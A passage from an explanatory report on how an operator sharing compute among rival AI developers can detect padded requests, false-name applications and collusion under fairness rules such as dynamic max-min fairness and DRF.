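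The experiment shortened the actual running times of 20 per cent of the jobs. The average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes, but some unchanged jobs waited longer because the scheduler reordered the queue. When the original order was kept, the average fell further, to 173 minutes. This shows that one user's running time affects other users' waits. It doesn't show how much users would exaggerate if they could choose, and the figures come from a single batch of jobs.

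This evidence gives an operator reason to expect padded requests even from users who aren't competing commercially, and to hesitate before treating unused hours as proof of a lie. But none of it is about rival AI developers, so the study can't show how often competing companies would lie deliberately or agree on their lies.

### Comparing requests with use

The most direct check is to compare what a developer requested with what it used. DiRAC, the British computing service for physics and astronomy, already reviews small projects that use less than 50 per cent of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 per cent. Unused credits expire every quarter. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend similar checks across UK facilities, with mild penalties at first, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers.

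This check would expose the developer in the earlier DRF example that claimed storage and left it empty. But a developer that expects a review can fill its spare hours with pointless jobs, and a deadline for using credits gives it another reason to do so. The check also misses the lies that benefit a developer under dynamic max-min fairness, because a developer that asks for too little uses everything it gets.

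### Finding out who is applying

Requiring applicants to disclose common ownership is especially important when allocations depend on past use, because a new name has no history. Suppose A received 80 units in the first round and B received 20, and each could use all 100 units available in the second. Dynamic max-min fairness would give A 20 units and B 80, bringing both totals to 100. If A applies under a new name, it gets 60 units and B gets only 40. Karma has a similar weakness, since each new user receives starting credits.

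A developer that applies under false names is unlikely to disclose them, so the operator would have to check company registers, bank details and the accounts that submit the jobs. Even accurate ownership records would miss a developer that applies through a contractor or university partner. They would also miss coalitions between companies with different owners, including companies linked by supply contracts.

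### Searching for profitable lies by computer

Before adopting a rule, an operator can have a computer try every joint lie in a small version of the problem. Suppose three developers share a pool for three rounds, and each needs either 0 or 8 units in a round. Their true needs can combine in 512 ways. For each combination, the computer compares the truthful result with the results of the 511 other combinations of reports, and looks for cases where at least one liar gains and no liar loses. This search takes 261,632 comparisons, a trivial number for a computer, and would find A's lie in the three-round example.

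The number of comparisons grows quickly. If developers can also need 4 units, it rises to 387 million, and adding a fourth developer takes it to 282 billion. Finding a profitable lie proves that the rule is vulnerable, but finding none proves only that the rule is safe in the cases searched. The example against DRF with unneeded resources has five developers, so a search limited to four would miss it. A search that counts only each developer's own compute will also miss lies that are profitable because of bribes or because they hurt a rival.

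### Watching for requests that move together

Once the rule is running, the operator can look for developers whose requests change at the same time. In A and B's exchange of favours, the operator would see one ask for nothing whenever the other asks for a lot.

Honest developers can produce the same pattern if their projects happen to alternate. Requests may also rise together because a new chip has become available or the operator has announced a larger pool. Coincidences are common with few developers and few rounds. If five developers each raise or lower their requests at random in four successive rounds, there is about a one-in-two chance that at least two of them will make the same sequence of moves. The operator would do better to use such patterns to decide whom to question than to penalize developers because of them. A coalition that has coordinated since the first round may show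 no change, and a developer that lies only once, in the round that matters most, will not show one either.
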